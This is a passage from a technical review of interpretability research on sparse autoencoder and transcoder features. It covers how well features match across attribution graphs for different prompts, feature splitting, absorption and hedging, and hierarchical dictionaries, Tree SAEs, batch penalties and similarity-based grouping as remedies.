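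Birardi and Paulo also compare the Dallas and Oakland graphs, which share 148 features. Another 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. The Jaccard overlap is 0.56, at about the 93rd percentile among the state pairs, so this pair, the field's standard example, is unusually easy to match. The shared features carry about 63% of the influence in each graph, so a merged circuit that kept only those features would leave out a substantial part of both.

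The same feature can have different labels on different prompts, so matching by label can miss features that matching by identity would find. Birardi and Paulo's automatic grouping method gave different names to 29 of the 148 features shared by the two graphs. Fifteen of them were "say Austin" features in one graph and "say Sacramento" features in the other. The method names such a feature after the word it seems to promote on a given prompt, so these are probably more general features for naming a capital.

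### Rewording a prompt

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports a cleaner test of rewording, although it uses SAE features rather than attribution graphs. Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase 300 English sentences and asked native speakers to check the results. Karne then compared the features active in Gemma-3-27B at the last token of each sentence and its paraphrase. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.63 across all layers, which corresponds to a shared fraction of about 77%. These SAEs have only 10 to 20 active features per token, so a paraphrase typically replaced about two to five of them.

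Karne counted every active feature, so pruning did not affect these results. But a paraphrase contains different words, and a model that encodes its input should represent some of those differences. The overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an unrelated Russian sentence. Many features therefore seem to depend on meaning across languages, and many others on the language or the wording. The SAEs are also small, with 16,384 features per layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the narrowest features in their largest dictionaries. However, Karne found the same general pattern when varying the SAE width.

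Karne also tested individual features, selecting those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and whose automatic labels described its content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and the features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the two differed only in their letters. A feature that fires on a sentence in two languages can therefore still miss it in a third. The comparison with English somewhat favors English, since Karne chose the features partly because they fired on the English original.

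Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made an even smaller change, adding one irrelevant word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of a factual question. They made attribution graphs for three small open models and sorted the nodes by how much their activations varied with the added word. They called the steadiest quarter "core" nodes and the least steady quarter "variant" nodes. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the variant nodes' average activation rose by 108% with a polite word and by 163% with the strongest insults. The core nodes' average activation fell by 32–42%, but this was statistically significant only for medium and strong insults.

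These percentages make the changes look larger than they are, because the variant nodes had low activations to begin with. The standardised effect sizes were all about 0.1 or less. Sorting nodes by how much their activations vary also guarantees that the variant group varies more. The influence figures are more informative because influence wasn't used to sort the nodes. On average, influence changed by 40% for core nodes, 45% for randomly chosen nodes and 49% for variant nodes. Nodes with steady activations are therefore only slightly steadier than other nodes in their effect on the answer, which matters for any merging rule that ranks features by influence.

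A word added at the end can't change the activations on the question before it, just as changing "Dallas" can't change the activations on the words before it. The changes must come from the added word and later positions, from Shimgekar and colleagues' rescaling of activations within each graph, or from differences in which nodes the graph includes. Many of the most active features responded to the added word, including a "banana" feature for "banana". The answers often changed too, and a different answer should have a different graph. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24% to 16% with random words. Shimgekar and colleagues show that graphs are sensitive to irrelevant words, but they don't report how many features the graphs had in common.

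*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a rewording test on circuits made of the model's own components rather than dictionary features. On one task with Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for the original and reworded instructions had an edge overlap of about 75%, while circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using different examples did. The coarse structure of a computation may be more stable than the features that describe it, though this result and Karne's come from different models and tasks.

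### Features that recur over many prompts

Pairwise overlap may understate consistency if graphs share a small set of important features and differ in the rest. Palit, Draye and colleagues looked for such a set in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness, rather than the model's next token. For each concept, the researchers recorded which features were present on each of 100 prompts and used this to predict the probe's score. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, and the researchers describe them as a stable core.

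The raw rates are more mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, one sentiment feature appeared on 87 of the 100 prompts and one reasoning feature on 71. The two main toxicity features each appeared on about half. One truthfulness feature appeared on 49, but three others that strongly affected the predicted score appeared on only 14 to 21.

A feature can appear far more often than chance and still be absent from most graphs. If a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, a feature that appears in 15% is fifteen times as common but still missing from 85%. A high ratio to chance also doesn't show that the core is a complete circuit, because even features present in every graph could carry only a small part of the influence on the probe. To show completeness, the researchers would need to measure how much of each graph's influence passes through the core and whether the core alone can reproduce the probe's score.

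The method of selecting features also affects the ratio. A feature that appears in only two or three graphs can do little to predict scores over 100 prompts, so the most predictive features will tend to be fairly common. But a feature that appears in every graph can't predict scores either, because its presence never varies. The selection method therefore produces some of the enrichment and excludes any feature that appears in every graph.

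A feature can also recur for reasons unrelated to the concept. The sentiment feature found on 87 prompts fires about equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a film review. A feature can also be absent because of a prompt's subject. The truthfulness prompts came from several datasets, including statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and one of the less common features responds to place names, which there is no reason to expect on a translation. The tracing method itself seems fairly stable. For a single prompt, graphs for probes at neighbouring layers had an overlap of about 0.9 from the early-middle layers onwards.

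Some researchers pool many examples into one circuit and then check whether another sample gives the same result. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports this check for SAE circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from two independent samples had an average node overlap of 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The edge overlaps were 0.77 and 0.58. These figures are higher than Birardi and Paulo's, but they don't measure agreement between individual prompts. If a dictionary split "country" by continent, as in the earlier example, two large samples would contain all four fragments at about the same rates. The pooled circuits could then match almost perfectly even though no fragment covers more than a quarter of the prompts.

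The combined effect of the features was even more stable. *CircuitSteer* averages their output directions into one vector per layer to steer the model. For sycophancy, the vectors from the two samples had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Different features could be substituting for one another, as fragments of a concept would. But averaging many directions also smooths out differences between unrelated features, so the similarity is only weak evidence of splitting.

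Recurrence across prompts can be low even for individual neurons, which no dictionary has split. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, each made of the most influential 10% of units on that example. It measures consistency as the share of an example's circuit made up of units that appear in the circuits of at least half of all the examples. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks but only 3.9% for individual neurons. The model may use different neurons on different examples, or the attribution method may pick them unreliably. Neuron circuits from a second attribution method on the same tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16 with those from the first.

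### Explanations that the measurements leave open

In most of these comparisons, some features should differ even if the dictionary works perfectly. Where researchers counted the nodes in a graph rather than all active features, pruning may also have removed matches.

| What the researchers compared | Can pruning remove matches? | What differs in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve "during" prompts | No | The context that calls for "during" |
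| Starting years in GPT-2 Small | No | The cut-off year |
| Graphs about different entities | Yes | The entity and the answer |
| Paraphrased sentences | No | The wording |
| Probe graphs over 100 prompts | Yes | The subject matter |
| Questions with one added word | Yes | The added word and sometimes the answer |

Counts of shared features can't distinguish splitting from absorption either. The truthfulness feature that appeared on 49 of 100 prompts could be one of two fragments of a concept, with the other fragment active on the remaining 51. It could be a parent feature that more specific features absorb on those 51 prompts. It could also have fired on all 100 prompts but fallen below the cut-off on 51, or the model might use what it represents on only 49. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to check the feature's activation before pruning, find out what else fires on the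 other 51 prompts, and test whether those features have the same effect on the model.

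## The case for training hierarchical dictionaries

If training for sparsity produces splitting and absorption, one remedy is to change the training. In an ordinary dictionary, which is flat, general and specific features compete for the same few active places. A hierarchical dictionary would keep a general "country" feature active alongside a "France" feature, so the general feature would appear in every graph where the concept matters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that splitting and absorption come from short-sighted training objectives rather than basic limits of SAEs.

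### A smaller dictionary and its costs

The simplest way to keep general features is to train a smaller dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 features on a small model trained on children's stories. In the 300-feature SAE, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature SAE, the closest equivalent didn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. The smaller dictionary would therefore be better for comparing graphs for stories about different girls.

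But a smaller dictionary has room for fewer concepts. Bussmann and colleagues cite an estimate that when an SAE doubles in size, about a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts. The smaller SAE leaves much of that content as reconstruction error, which would end up in the error nodes of an attribution graph. Training several sizes and choosing between them doesn't solve this, because separately trained dictionaries have no shared feature IDs to match by.

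In the earlier spelling example, "starts with S" (direction $u$) is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with "the word is *short*" (direction $v$) on another 5%. The average squared length of the activation is therefore $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$. A dictionary with a single feature for $u$ misses $v$ on 5% of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.05, a sixth of the average squared length.

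Training can do slightly better by tilting the feature towards $v$. If the feature reads and writes the unit vector along $u + tv$, the expected error is

$$E(t) = 0.30 - \frac{0.20 + 0.05(1+t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

which is 0.050 at $t = 0$ and falls to a minimum of 0.038 at about $t = 0.24$. The best single feature is therefore a blend of the two concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this blending *feature hedging*. They trained a one-feature SAE on artificial data with the same probabilities, and the feature contained about a quarter as much of the child concept as of the parent.

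Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few features for the concepts in the data and those concepts are correlated. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in that case or in the parent-child case, because a feature that mixes the two concepts fires no more often than one that represents only one of them.

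To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged and the original version. If an old feature had partly represented a missing concept, its output direction should shift once the concept has its own feature. They found some hedging in every SAE they tested, up to 65,536 features, and much more in those with 4,096 features or fewer. In one case they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

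Hedging is probably less harmful to matching than absorption, because the blended feature still fires wherever the parent concept occurs. However, hedging can create false edges. On the word "snake", the blended feature above writes about 0.22 of the "short" direction, so any later feature that reads this direction has an incoming edge that matches nothing in the model. An opposite edge from an error node cancels it, but a reader who looks only at the features would see a connection between "starts with S" and a word that isn't in the prompt.

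### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and choose a set of sizes $M$. Their main SAEs have 65,536 features, with nested dictionaries made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features, and then all of them. For each input, the SAE computes the feature activations once and produces five reconstructions, one from each nested dictionary. The loss adds up the five errors:

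$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is a standard extra term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. A separate rule, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active features by keeping only the largest activations in each batch.

The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct every input on their own, so training favours common, general concepts for them. In the spelling example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature and the full dictionary also has the "short" feature. If the features are clean, the inner dictionary misses only $v$ when "short" appears, and its average error is 0.05. If the "short" feature has absorbed the parent, the inner dictionary produces nothing on that word, so it misses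 both $u$ and $v$ and its average error is 0.10. The full dictionary reconstructs everything exactly in both cases.

Unlike flat training, the nested loss therefore gives the absorbing solution an extra error of 0.05. That solution still saves an average of 0.05 active features per input, so absorption can occur if other features make good enough use of the freed places. The nested loss also discourages splitting, because five fragments of one concept would take up five places in a small inner dictionary.

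This protection applies only between levels. If a parent and its child are both among the first 2,048 features, both are used in all five reconstructions, so the nested loss does not favor keeping the parent active. More levels should therefore reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found slightly less absorption with ten levels than with five, and more with three, but ten levels also gave worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret.

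On the first-letter task, with an average of 40 active features per token, the five-level Matryoshka SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a flat BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the flat SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations rather than 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

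The flat SAE's rate of 49% is much higher than the 12.7% reported for the sparsest of the Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer. The Gemma Scope SAEs were narrower and trained differently, and the absorption test has more than one version, so the comparison within each study is more informative than the rates themselves. The gains from Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on the task. They did not clearly outperform the alternatives on small models trained on board games, where researchers know which board features to look for.

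### The parent feature as the matching node

The "Lily" case from the children's stories shows how an intact parent would help with matching. Suppose a model continues three stories, about Lily, Sue and Mary, with the word "she", and a later feature, "say *she*", reads the "female" direction with weight $w$. Suppose also that we make attribution graphs using transcoders that represent these names the way the SAEs above do.

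With an absorbing dictionary, the "female" feature fires only on Mary. The "Lily" and "Sue" features each write the "female" direction themselves, so each has its own edge of weight $w$ to "say *she*". With a hierarchical dictionary, the "female" feature fires on all three names and has the same edge to "say *she*" in every graph.

| | Absorbing dictionary | Hierarchical dictionary |
|---|---|---|
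| Source of the edge to "say *she*", Lily story | "Lily" | "female" |
| Source of the edge, Sue story | "Sue" | "female" |
| Source of the edge, Mary story | "female" | "female" |
| Features shared by the Lily and Sue graphs | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Edges shared by the Lily and Sue graphs | 0 | 1 |

The intersection of the three hierarchical graphs contains the whole mechanism, and we don't have to decide which features belong together. The feature overlap between the Lily and Sue graphs rises only from a third to a half, because each name still has its own feature. The name features have no edge to "say *she*", so pruning would probably remove them.

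A hierarchical dictionary could also help distinguish absorption from a real difference in the model. If the model had memorised that Lily takes "she" without using the general concept, the edge in the Lily graph would come from the "Lily" feature even though the "female" feature was active. An absorbing dictionary gives the same graph whether or not the model has memorised the pronoun for Lily.

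A hierarchical dictionary helps only if it has a parent feature at the right level of generality. Matryoshka training selects general features by how much they improve reconstruction, so a concept that matters to a mechanism may be too rare to appear in the inner levels. For example, an intact feature for place names may be of little use for analyzing a circuit that depends on "capital of a US state".

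### Hedging in the inner levels

The main objection to Matryoshka SAEs is that their inner levels are small dictionaries, and small dictionaries hedge. Chanin and colleagues argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. We can see this in the spelling example by letting the parent feature tilt towards the child and letting the child feature correct the full reconstruction where it can. With equal weight on both levels, the best parent lies along $u + 0.12v$ and has a total error of 0.044, compared with 0.050 for the clean parent, so a slightly blended feature minimizes the nested loss.

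The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* gives a possible example of hedging in Gemma-2-2B. One of the most general features at layer 12 seems to respond to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, but very noisily. According to the post, hedging may affect frequent features like this even if absorption doesn't.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner levels less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

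This is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE if every $\beta_m$ is 1, and a flat SAE if all but the last are 0. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to what the parent feature reads, while absorption subtracts it, so the right weights should make the two roughly cancel. In the spelling example, lowering the inner weight to 0.25 reduces the tilt from 0.12 to 0.05. But it also reduces the extra error from absorption from 0.05 to about 0.01, so training discourages absorption less.

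In an artificial test with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, the SAE beat both the flat and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including one for splitting, and kept absorption low. It eliminated neither problem. The balance point for each parent depends on how often its children occur, so one set of weights can't suit every feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each feature but leave this to later work.

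The choice of weights matters. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each level by the number of features it added, reconstructions improved but absorption got worse. A researcher who wants parent features for matching might reasonably accept more hedging than one who wants accurate edges, because a slightly blended parent is still present in every graph.

### Tying child features to their parents

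A Matryoshka SAE has general and specific features but no record of which specific features belong to which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build that record into the dictionary. They arrange the features in levels and assign each one either to a parent in an earlier level or to the root of the tree, which places no condition on it. A child can fire only when its parent does:

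$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\mathrm{parent}(i)}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each level has to reconstruct the input together with the levels before it, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the algorithm moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

A child in this tree can't completely absorb its own parent, because the child can fire only when the parent does. Absorption can still occur elsewhere in the dictionary. If the "short" feature is assigned to the root or to an unrelated parent, it could fire when "starts with S" does not. Partial absorption is also possible, because the condition requires only that the parent's activation be above zero.

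Cao and colleagues tested hierarchical SAEs with about 25,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Splitting and absorption were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better than in either Matryoshka or flat SAEs, but the rigid structure left more features that never fired. Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly cover different cases, as the fragments of a split concept do.

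When graphs from two prompts contain different children of one parent, the explicit tree could let us match them through that parent. But Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is weak evidence of a shared meaning. One of their features responds to time words such as "today" and "morning", and a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires only when this time feature is weakly active. Matching through that parent would equate a political word with a weekday. Another feature fires on about 20% of all tokens and satisfies the firing condition for many unrelated features, but the researchers could not identify a meaning for it.

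They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to find the direction of the child concept, and require the output directions of both the parent and the child to point towards it. The loss encourages pairs that meet this condition, and Tree SAEs contained many more of them than the other SAEs did. Some pairs in the tree still don't meet it, so a researcher would need to check a parent before using it to match nodes.

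### Penalising similar features across a batch

The penalty for extra active features applies to one input at a time, which means that it can't detect a concept moving from one feature to another between inputs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that depends on a whole batch. For each of the $k$ features, they find the feature $j$ with the most similar output direction and add

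$$\mathcal{L}_{C2R} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_{ij}^2 \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \big)$$

to the loss. $Z_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s activations over the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two output directions, with negative values set to zero.

If a concept occurs with strength 1 on 100 inputs in a batch, a single feature for it has a norm of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Two fragments that each cover 50 of those inputs have norms of about 7.1, which add up to 14.1. The batch penalty is therefore higher when the concept is split, whereas an ordinary sparsity penalty is the same in both cases because one feature is active per input. The factor $\rho^2$ restricts the batch penalty to features that point in similar directions, so that it doesn't push unrelated concepts together.

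The same factor works against absorption. In the spelling example, the clean features incur no penalty because their output directions are perpendicular. An absorbing "short" feature writes $u + v$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $u$, so the pair is penalised. Without this factor, the penalty would be smallest at partial absorption. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, the norms add up to 22.9 for the clean features, 22.4 for features about a third of the way to full absorption and 24.1 for full absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption only above a threshold, which 88.1% of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs exceeded.

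They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and also tested two larger models. In each case, an average of 100 features were active per token. The table gives the absorption rates.

| Model and layer | Flat (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
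| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Jin and colleagues write that C2R has the lowest absorption on both larger models, but in their own figures Matryoshka has lower absorption on Llama-3-8B. C2R's advantage is in reconstruction, and it is small. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, C2R scored 0.963, compared with 0.962 for the flat SAE and 0.960 for the Matryoshka SAE, on a scale where 1 means the SAE leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. For matching, the lower absorption of Matryoshka SAEs therefore seems to matter more.

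The evidence on splitting is weaker. At layer 12, the flat SAE needed 1.10 features per letter and C2R needed 1.04, or between two and three extra features over the whole alphabet for the flat SAE and one for C2R. The flat SAE hardly split first letters, so the test left little room for improvement. It also doesn't show whether C2R would reunite a concept like "country" that a dictionary had split by continent. Those fragments might have fairly different output directions, which would make the penalty weak. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the penalty could suppress distinct concepts with similar directions.

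### A stable core across training runs

Parent features are less useful if a new training run produces different ones. Two researchers with separately trained dictionaries couldn't match their graphs by feature identity, even if neither dictionary had absorption. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to extract a small core of features that can be reused across dictionaries.

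They start with a trained Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and score the features in its smallest level by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. On one token, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\lvert a_j \, g^\top \bar{w}_j \rvert$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's activation, $\bar{w}_j$ its output direction scaled to length 1, and $g$ the gradient of the model's prediction loss at that point. They take a high percentile of these scores over many tokens and keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total. They then train a new SAE in which the selected features read the same directions as before, while everything else starts again from random values. After seven rounds of selection and retraining, 197 features had survived both of the last two rounds.

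As a check, they trained another SAE with 197 random directions in place of the core. Those features almost stopped activating during training, while the distilled core stayed in use. SAEs built around the core also had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but automatic descriptions of their features were much less accurate when few features were active. In the main version, the core features don't count towards the limit on active features, so the limit doesn't push training to turn them off. A version that does count them gave similar overall results.

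This is weaker than agreement between independent runs, because Martin-Linares and Ling copy the core features' encoder directions from each SAE to the next and freeze them. Each SAE learns new thresholds and decoder directions, so the same core feature could fire on different inputs and have different outgoing edges in graphs made with two of these dictionaries. The core also depends on the settings. With 20 to 80 active features per token, few features survived from round to round, and the final core comes from SAEs with about 320 active features outside the core. For matching prompts within a single dictionary, the method's main benefit is probably lower absorption.

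### Tests on transcoders and attribution graphs

Researchers developed and tested all of these methods on SAEs, each trained at a single layer. No one seems to have published a test of whether a hierarchical dictionary makes attribution graphs for related prompts more alike, or whether these training objectives reduce absorption in transcoders. The first-letter results make an improvement plausible, since transcoder training also rewards having few active features. But a transcoder predicts what an MLP adds to the residual stream, so its most useful general features may differ from those of an SAE at the same layer.

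The closest thing to a practical trial is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. It includes transcoders for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and CLTs for the two smallest models. Neuronpedia announces support for circuit tracing with the new dictionaries in its online demonstration, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) lists Matryoshka training among the techniques used for the collection, but McDougall and colleagues mention it specifically for the SAEs. They start their multi-layer dictionaries from the early, more general features of single-layer ones. This might help a CLT keep general features, though later training could still stop those features from firing in some cases where they apply.

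Gemma Scope 2 makes it much easier to build graphs with hierarchical dictionaries, but it has no matching pairs trained with and without the nested loss, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of that loss. Its dictionaries vary in width, sparsity, random seed and whether they include a direct linear path from input to output. If graphs made with Gemma Scope 2 overlapped more than graphs made with older transcoders, the cause could be the newer model, the sparsity or the dictionary size rather than the nested loss.

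For a fair test, researchers could train two sets of transcoders that differ only in the nested loss, then make graphs for the same prompts with both. The hierarchical dictionary should increase overlap more between related prompts than between unrelated ones, because a feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens will appear in many graphs and raise their overlap whatever the prompts are about. Researchers could also intervene on the shared parents and on random features, to check that the parents have more effect on the model's output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a suitable control, a random set with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the groups that represent the concepts of interest.

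The test should also track the error nodes. In the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, unexplained variance at one layer rose from 28% to 30%. That is a small increase for one SAE, but an attribution graph uses transcoders at every layer, and errors at each could hide part of the mechanism that the parent features were meant to reveal.

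## The case for grouping features into families by similarity

Retraining a dictionary is expensive and does nothing for graphs that researchers have already made. A cheaper option is to keep the dictionary and join related features into *families*, which then serve as the nodes to match. For the twelve questions about capitals, the four "country" fragments would form one family, with the same breadth and peak as an unsplit feature. To find the edge from family $F$ to family $G$ on one prompt, we add the edges between their members:

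$$A_{F \to G} = \sum_{s \in F} \sum_{t \in G} A_{s \to t}$$

Grouping adds no reconstruction error, and a researcher can undo it or try another grouping on the same graphs. Families also apply to new prompts, because they depend only on the dictionary and on how its features behave on ordinary text. The groups in *ADAG* (2026), by contrast, are based on attributions on chosen prompts. It is difficult to decide which features are similar enough to group together.

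### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on input $x$, and $d_j$ its output direction, scaled to length 1. Direction similarity and co-activation similarity are

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}} = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{act}} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(h_j h_k)}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j)\;\mathrm{rms}(h_k)}$$

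Here "mean" is the average over inputs and "rms" is the square root of the average squared value. Co-activation similarity is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the features never fire on the same input. For causal similarity, we remove feature $j$'s contribution on input $x$ and record the change in the model's output, $e_j(x)$. We then compare the changes caused by the two features:

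$$s_{\mathrm{caus}} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\langle e_j, e_k \rangle}{\mathrm{rms}\,\lVert e_j \rVert\;\;\mathrm{rms}\,\lVert e_k \rVert}$$

Direction similarity and co-activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In the first, the model represents a concept along a direction $g$ with varying strength $z$. One feature fires when $z$ is at most 2, the other fires when $z$ is above 2, and both write along $g$. Their direction similarity is 1 and their co-activation similarity is 0. In the second, the activation is always $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular, and the dictionary has one feature for each direction. Both features fire at strength $z$ on every input, so their co-activation similarity is 1 and their direction similarity is 0.

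The example with two strengths is a simple case of splitting. Suppose instead that "country" splits evenly into four fragments that all write the same direction. If the unsplit feature has a mean squared activation of $m$, each fragment has $m/4$, and

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(\text{country}, \text{fragment}) = \frac{m/4}{\sqrt{m \cdot m/4}} = 0.5, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(\text{fragment}, \text{other fragment}) = 0$$

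The split dictionary doesn't contain the unsplit feature, so only the second figure is available when grouping its features. Grouping by co-activation would therefore miss the fragments completely, but grouping by direction similarity can find them.

Causal similarity misses them too. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, and at least one of two fragments is inactive on every input, so their causal similarity is also 0. If the later layers respond linearly, with the same matrix $J$ on every input, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

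$$s_{\mathrm{caus}} = \rho_{\mathrm{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

The cosine on the right is useful by itself because it compares the features' effects on the output when each is active, whether or not they are ever active together.

| Pair | Direction | Co-activation | Causal effect | Effect when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit "country" and one fragment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two fragments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

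Features from two different dictionaries often activate together when their directions are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For pairs with a direction similarity above 0.5, the $R^2$ between direction similarity and activation similarity was 0.87. But each of those dictionaries needed its own feature for a given concept. Within one dictionary, training for sparsity discourages two features with the same direction from firing together, because one could replace both.

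Real fragments probably don't write identical directions either. If each writes the "country" direction plus an equally strong direction for its own continent, the similarity between two fragments' directions is only 0.5. If the shared part is $r$ times as strong as the continent part, the similarity is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which reaches 0.7 only when $r$ is about 1.5.

### Comparing the contexts in which features fire

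Two features can fire in similar contexts without ever firing on the same token. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, therefore measure the distance between features using the model's hidden states. For each feature, they collect the hidden states at the tokens where the feature is most active and weight them by its activation. The distance between two features is the least movement needed to turn one weighted set of hidden states into the other. Fragments that fire on "France" and "Kenya" could be close by this measure, since a model is likely to represent the two words similarly.

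The measure also works across layers, where output directions are harder to compare. This matters for attribution graphs because a supernode can span many layers. The Texas supernode in the Gemma annotation runs from layer 4 to layer 20. When Cao and colleagues used the measure to match SAE features between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 59% of the matched pairs to be similar. For two methods that compare output directions, the figures were 20% and 17%.

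On circuits, the advantage was smaller. The researchers divided SAE circuits of 200 nodes into 20 groups. A language model then described half of a group's members and used the description to pick out another member from among features of other groups. For Gemma-2-2B, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 62% and 55% when the groups came from the two direction-based methods. For GPT-2 Small, the figures were 74%, 72% and 72%. Groups that are easy to describe score well on this test, which doesn't check whether a group's members have the same effect on the model.

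Cao and colleagues also looked for recurring groups by clustering the features in many circuits for similar tasks and counting how often two features shared a supernode. For increasing sequences, this produced one group that recognises opening brackets and another that responds to repetition of earlier text. This experiment is their closest to matching across prompts. However, if each circuit came from a single prompt, two fragments active on different prompts could never share a supernode, and the count would miss them. Computing distances between all features in the dictionary before looking at any graph would be safer for matching.

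### A transport plan between two dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues use their similarities to compare whole dictionaries. Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's *energy*, the total of the features' mean squared activations. A *transport plan* then moves the weights $a_j$ of one dictionary onto the weights $b_k$ of the other. If $P_{jk}$ is the amount moved from feature $j$ to feature $k$, the plan minimises

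$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b), \qquad c_{jk} = 2(1 - s_{jk})$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the chosen similarity. Every feature has to send exactly its own weight, and every feature in the other dictionary has to receive exactly its own. The $\varepsilon$ term spreads the weight slightly and guarantees a single solution.

If one dictionary has "country" and the other has four equal fragments of it, the plan sends a quarter of the weight to each fragment. Matching "country" only to its nearest neighbour would leave the other three fragments unmatched.

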